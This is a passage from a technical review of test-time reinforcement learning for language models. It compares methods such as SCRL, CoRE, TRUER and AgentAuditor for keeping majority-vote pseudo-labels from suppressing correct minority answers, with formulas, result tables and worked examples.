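The paper tests two remedies. The first, Adv-Clip, limits every advantage to between −2 and 2. This lowers the advantage of responses that match the majority answer only when that answer's vote share is below 20%. It also reduces the penalty on dissenting responses when the vote share exceeds 80%, which helps when the minority is correct.

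The second, Adv-Res, multiplies each response's advantage by

$$1 + \frac{\bar H - H}{\bar H},$$

where $H$ is the response's average token entropy and $\bar H$ is the mean of $H$ over all the responses. The adjustment is at most 20% either way. At a vote share of 10%, an advantage of 3 therefore becomes something between 2.4 and 3.6, still far above the 0.65 at a vote share of 70%. Adv-Res also applies to negative advantages, so if a correct response loses the vote, it can get a penalty up to 20% larger for being written confidently.

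### Gains on AIME, losses on MATH-500

Liu and colleagues tested the tree and the two advantage adjustments separately:

| Accuracy (%) | TTRL | With the tree | With Adv-Clip | With Adv-Res |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 48.9 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
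| Qwen2.5-3B, AMC | 40.7 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 32.3 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 61.3 |

The tree improved seven of the nine results while using fewer tokens. Its largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2024, from 10.0% to 16.9%, but the same model's score fell from 63.7% to 59.5% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems, while the loss on MATH-500 is about 21.

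Liu and colleagues don't explain the loss. Correlated votes could have made the pseudo-labels noisier, but Llama also did worse on MATH-500 with Adv-Res, which doesn't need a tree. Liu and colleagues also seem to have copied the TTRL scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama from Zuo and colleagues instead of rerunning TTRL, since the scores match the published results to the decimal. If so, small differences from the TTRL baseline could come from the setup.

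### ECHO and the risk of pruning correct answers

Six months later, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *ECHO* that most of ETTRL's branches often fall within a few stretches of text, because improbable tokens tend to occur close together. Leaves from neighboring forks share nearly the same opening, which would make their votes more dependent on each other.

ECHO varies the number of branches from one to four, adding more where entropy is high and confidence is low. It also stops a branch early if its confidence falls below a threshold, if its recent confidence is low and keeps declining, or if its entropy keeps jumping. Stopped branches never reach an answer, so they aren't counted in the majority vote.

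The paper defines confidence as the average probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens, which can't exceed $1/k$. But its settings include thresholds of 1 and 1.2, so the code probably uses a different scale.

After training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.3% over five benchmarks with ECHO and 50.6% with ETTRL's tree. These figures measure coverage with 16 attempts, so they don't show whether ECHO's majority answers were more accurate. The paper also gives two different AIME 2025 scores for ECHO with this model and training set, 33.3% in the main results table and 54.3% in the ablation table.

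Whether pruning helps a correct minority depends on which branches have low confidence. Suppose the correct answer is 75, and 60 branches would produce 24 votes for 90, 18 for 75 and 18 for scattered answers. If pruning removes half the branches leading to 90 and none leading to 75, the correct answer wins 18 to 12. If it removes a quarter of those leading to 90 and half of those leading to 75, the wrong answer wins by a wider margin, 18 to 9. Bahuguna found that token probabilities did not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. If ECHO's confidence measure has the same weakness, pruning will usually leave the wrong majority in place.

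Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can remove correct solutions, especially when a problem needs a long derivation that the model writes with low confidence. On AIME 2024, raising the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 1.2 reduced coverage from 30.0% to 16.7%, a difference of only four problems, but lowering it to 0.2 also gave 16.7%. The evidence from AMC is stronger. Coverage there was 75.9% when ECHO averaged recent confidence over eight steps and 60.2% when it used two, probably because brief dips then ended more branches. Neither test measured how many pruned branches would have been correct.

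Pruning also doesn't help if the model rarely finds the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that the vote may then settle on a wrong answer. When they trained on ReClor, a set of logic and reading questions, coverage on MATH-500 fell from 83.0% to 81.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.6% to 89.2% for Qwen3-8B. They attribute such losses partly to the mismatch between the training and test questions.

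## Protecting a correct minority: four methods

Four methods from 2026 try to protect a correct answer when a wrong one wins the vote. SCRL and CoRE only reweight the answers, wording and token probabilities that the model has already produced. PC-Dr.DPO does too, but Wang and colleagues designed it for cases where a wrong answer wins because of an unlucky sample, rather than because it is the model's most likely answer. Reweighting can protect a correct minority only if something other than the number of votes distinguishes it from the wrong majority. TRUER and AgentAuditor each add information from a second model trained on questions with known answers.

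### SCRL: rewarding only clear majorities

*What If Consensus Lies?* introduces SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning), a modified form of TTRL. SCRL labels an answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, it labels no answer as correct.

SCRL also gives negative labels to answers that are both rare and uncertain. An answer gets one if fewer than 12.5% of the samples end in it and their average token entropy is at least as high as the average for the question. Let $p(a)$ be the share of samples that end in answer $a$, $H(a)$ their average entropy and $\bar H$ the average over all samples. A response that ends in $a$ earns

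$$R = p(a)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ positive}] + \big(p(a) - 0.125\big)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ negative}] - 0.1\,\big(H(a) - \bar H\big).$$

Suppose that 20 samples for the bee problem include six that answer 90, five that answer 75, and nine with different answers, all uncertain enough for a negative label. With 30% of the samples, 90 misses the threshold. Leaving out the small entropy term, the results are:

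| Answer | Samples | SCRL reward | Advantage, SCRL | Advantage, TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (wrong) | 6 | 0 | +0.90 | +1.53 |
| 75 (correct) | 5 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.65 |
| Nine other answers | 1 each | −0.075 | −1.11 | −0.65 |

SCRL doesn't choose between 90 and 75, but it no longer penalizes the correct answer for coming second.

The negative labels are necessary for the improvement over TTRL. Qwen2.5-3B scored 41.5% on AMC with them but only 37.7% without them, which is less than the 39.4% it scored with TTRL. Withholding rewards from weak majorities was not enough by itself, presumably because the model then learned very little from many questions.

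The entropy condition is meant to protect rare correct answers. In Qwen2.5-3B's first samples on AMC, correct solutions had lower average entropy than incorrect ones (0.225 versus 0.279). But these averages mix easy and hard questions, so entropy may be no better than Bahuguna's confidence signals at identifying the right answer to a given question.

SCRL helped most on hard problems with few samples. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 with SCRL and 16.8% with TTRL. With 64 samples, SCRL's lead shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. Across five benchmarks, the model's average with 32 samples was 7.7 points higher with SCRL than with TTRL, but about 5.4 of those points came from Minerva, a set of physics-based math problems on which TTRL's training broke down. On GPQA, where wrong majorities are common, the two methods always scored within a point of each other.

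Strict thresholds can also lower scores. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 33.5% with TTRL when both used 64 samples. The model's answers were widely scattered, and correct answers in slightly different forms split the vote further, so SCRL often gave no positive label.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that correct answers often win early votes before they disappear. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse during TTRL or never succeeded, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training.

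TTRL-Guard tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes. While the majority changes often, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small reward. TTRL-Guard also shrinks updates on unstable questions and skips some updates on questions whose majority has settled after being contested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% accuracy over four math benchmarks with TTRL-Guard and 42.3% with TTRL. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.7% with TTRL-Guard and 57.6% with TTRL.

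### CoRE: links between responses

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, replace the vote count with a graph of the responses:

1. CoRE links every two responses that end in the same answer. Responses with different answers have no link.
2. Each link has a strength of $0.1 + 0.9\,S$, where $S$ measures how similar the wording of the two solutions is.
3. Links between less confident responses become weaker. If $c_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in response $i$, its weight is $w_i = e^{(c_i - c_{\max})/0.25}$, and CoRE multiplies each link by $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$.
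4. All responses start with equal shares of a fixed total. CoRE then repeatedly increases the shares of responses with strong links to others that hold large shares, and reduces the rest.

The answer with the largest final combined share becomes the pseudo-label. Each response receives a reward between 0 and 1, based on how strongly it connects to the winning group.

Suppose that $n$ correct responses have links of strength $c$, and that a larger group of $m$ wrong responses has links of strength $d$. If $\rho$ is the correct group's total share divided by the wrong group's, each update changes it to

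$$\rho' = \frac{c\,(1-1/n)}{d\,(1-1/m)}\,\rho^2.$$

The ratio starts at $n/m$, so it grows only if

$$c > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,d.$$

For four correct responses to beat seven wrong ones, the correct group's links must be more than $6/3 = 2$ times as strong. If all links have a strength of 0.8, the wrong answer wins. But suppose the typical token probability is 0.90 in the correct solutions and 0.74 in the wrong ones, a gap of about 0.2 in log-probability. The confidence weights then reduce the strength of the wrong group's links to $0.8 \times e^{-0.2/0.25} = 0.36$. The correct group's links, still at 0.8, are now 2.2 times as strong, and its share rises from 36% to 39%, 44%, 55%, 74% and 94% over five updates.

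Similar wording alone could not have done this. CoRE compares solutions by the four-character sequences they share, which keeps $S$ between 0.5 and 1. Link strengths before the confidence step therefore range only from 0.55 to 1, so one group's links can be at most 1.82 times as strong as another's at that point.

In one geometry problem, 14 of 64 samples gave the wrong angle, 35°, and eight gave the correct one, 75°. The required ratio was $13/7 = 1.86$, just beyond what wording could achieve. The correct solutions had slightly higher confidence, by 0.05 in log-probability, which lowered the requirement to about 1.52. CoRE chose 75°, while the graph without confidence and a confidence-weighted vote without the graph both chose 35°.

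Such cases were rare. On 128 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Mehrish and Vascon found that CoRE corrected ten wrong majorities and overturned four correct ones. In most of the ten, the majority consisted of empty or repetitive outputs, which a confidence-weighted vote also rejected, and only one correction required the graph.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of correctness, because a model can make the same mistake in nearly the same words every time.

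Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. On GPQA, the seven models averaged 30.4% with CoRE, 29.2% with TTRL and 31.5% with the confidence-weighted vote, so the graph didn't help there.

### TRUER: a judge trained on answer keys

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, the rectifier, to judge individual solutions. The rectifier learns from a separate set of questions with known answers. The MATH-500 experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 130 questions with their answers for the rectifier and the other 370 without answers for TTRL-style training.

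The rectifier reads a question and a sampled solution, writes a short justification, and gives a score $s$ from 0 to 9. During its own training, it earns

$$1 - 2\left(\frac{s}{9} - c\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer key marks the solution correct and 0 otherwise. A score of 9 for a wrong solution therefore earns −1, and a score of 0 earns 1. Training emphasizes solutions for which the vote is misleading, so a correct minority solution counts about 32 times as much as a correct majority one.

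Shen and colleagues then freeze the rectifier and use it to correct the votes on the unlabeled questions. The rectifier scores one solution that gives the majority answer, and if the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If the score is lower, the rectifier scores one solution that gives the runner-up answer and applies the same threshold. If both scores are below 5, no solution earns a reward.

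On MATH-500, this mainly prevented wrong rewards and seldom found the right answer. Over 2,880 votes, the rectifier replaced 48 wrong labels with correct ones and withheld rewards for another 357 wrong labels and 99 correct majorities. TRUER reduced the number of wrong solutions that earned a reward by 73% and the number of correct ones by 2.1%. Simply requiring the majority to lead by ten votes out of 32 would have reduced them by 75% and 6.1%, respectively.

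TRUER was more accurate than TTRL in all nine configurations. The gain was 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and 10.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC 2023. TRUER also uses more computation. When Shen and colleagues gave TTRL about the same number of GPU-hours, its score with Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023 rose from 56.1% to 59.1%, almost matching TRUER's 59.4%. With Llama, TRUER was still 12.7 points ahead.

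The rectifier adds both labeled data and, in most configurations, a more capable model. Tests with an untrained rectifier help to separate the two:

| Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B (%) | TTRL | Untrained rectifier | Trained rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, 4B rectifier | 56.09 | 59.22 | 59.38 |
| AIME 2024, 4B rectifier | 20.21 | 23.02 | 24.79 |
| AIME 2024, 1.7B rectifier | 20.21 | 18.96 | 21.46 |

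The larger rectifier produced most of its gain without any labels. A rectifier of the same size as the model produced a loss without labels and a small gain with them. These are single training runs on 30 or 40 questions, so the exact differences may not replicate.

### AgentAuditor: comparing solutions where they diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that chooses a final answer using finished solutions from several language-model agents, usually three. It doesn't change the agents' weights.

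It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, which turns the solutions into a tree. Wherever the tree forks, an auditor model sees the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better branch.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted the host as a seventh eater. Both mistakes are easier to see at the fork than in a full solution.

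Merging combines ten versions of the same argument into one branch, whereas in CoRE they would strengthen one another. However, the auditor's prompt still lists how many agents support each branch. To make the auditor rely less on this number, Yang and colleagues use DPO to train it on forks from problems with known answers, favoring the branch that leads to the correct answer. Like TRUER, the trained version depends on labeled data.

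The main test separates questions with a correct majority from those on which the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right:

| Correct answer chosen (%) | GSM8K, majority wrong | GSM8K, majority right | AMC, majority wrong | AMC, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Judge that reads whole solutions | 6.70 | 89.60 | 72.73 | 83.33 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 34.65 | 76.87 | 3.64 | 75.00 |
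| AgentAuditor | 65.35 | 97.28 | 81.82 | 91.67 |

This is strong evidence that comparing branches can recover a correct minority answer. The overall gains over majority voting were smaller, averaging about 3.2 points, because most questions are not of this kind and the auditor also overturned some correct majorities. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, which already scored over 92% on GSM8K, the gain was at most 0.7 points.

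The comparison raises scores even without labels. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, majority voting scored 29.8%, an untrained auditor 32.3% and a trained one 34.2%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores were 59.9%, 60.9% and 63.4%, in the same order.

### Adding evidence from a program

Running a program can provide evidence that doesn't depend on another model's assessment. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a verifier model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20.8%, from 15.8% with TTRL.

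Running the code catches arithmetic slips, but the program may repeat a misreading, such as adding 30 and 60 in the bee problem. The verifier was right about only 73% of this model's solutions. Counting only verified solutions worked less well than giving them extra votes, because it let the verifier's mistakes do more harm.

The check is more useful when the program can test an answer against the original problem. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, so a logic solver can test whether a proposed solution fits every statement. TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

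### When nearly every sample is wrong

Suppose 60 of 64 samples confidently answer 90 to the bee problem and four answer 75. The table compares this case with one in which all 64 answer 90.

| Method | Added information | 60 samples answer 90 | All 64 answer 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRL | None | Rewards 90 | No update |
| TTRL-Guard | None | Rewards 90 | No update |
| CoRE | None | Rewards 90 | Rewards the most typical wording |
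| Tool verification | Code execution, verifier model | Rewards 90 | No update |
| TRUER | Labeled data, rectifier model | Can switch to 75 | No update |
| AgentAuditor | Labeled data, auditor model | Can choose 75 | Returns 90 |

SCRL gives the same advantages as TTRL here. The answer 90 easily passes both thresholds, and with only two different rewards in the group, GRPO's normalization removes any difference in the size of the rewards. Each correct solution gets an advantage of −3.87. TTRL-Guard doesn't protect 75 either, because it has far less than a quarter of the votes.

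For CoRE, the correct group's links would have to be about 20 times as strong ($59/3$). Even with the most favorable wording, this is impossible if the typical token probability in the wrong solutions is above about 0.55. Even when all samples agree, CoRE can reward some more than others because their wording differs. If the shared answer is wrong, CoRE may train the model to write the most typical version of the mistake.

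Tool verification fails even with a perfect verifier, because the four verified solutions, at five votes each, get only 20 votes against the majority's 60. The correct answer would need at least 11 of the 64 samples to win.

TRUER can still recover 75 because the rectifier judges one solution per answer, however many samples gave that answer. In one MATH problem, it repeatedly rejected a popular wrong answer, 3, in favor of the correct answer, 1. After training with TRUER, 24 of 32 samples were correct, compared with none after TTRL. But if the rectifier also leaves out the returning bees, it will accept 90. On AMC 2023, the trained 4B rectifier accepted 18% of the wrong answers from a TTRL-trained model.

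AgentAuditor can also recover 75 if its auditor detects the missing bees, but it usually has only three solutions to work with. If each agent independently had a 94% chance of answering 90, all three would give that answer 82% of the time, and the auditor would have no differing answers to compare.

None of these methods can select an answer that no sample contains. No sample contained the correct answer in 83% of the majority vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% of its errors on TriviaQA. Fixing those errors requires a source that can supply a new answer, such as retrieved documents or a model that solves the problem itself. rStar's checker cannot supply one because it only selects among existing paths. Even a new source may make the same mistake as the original model.
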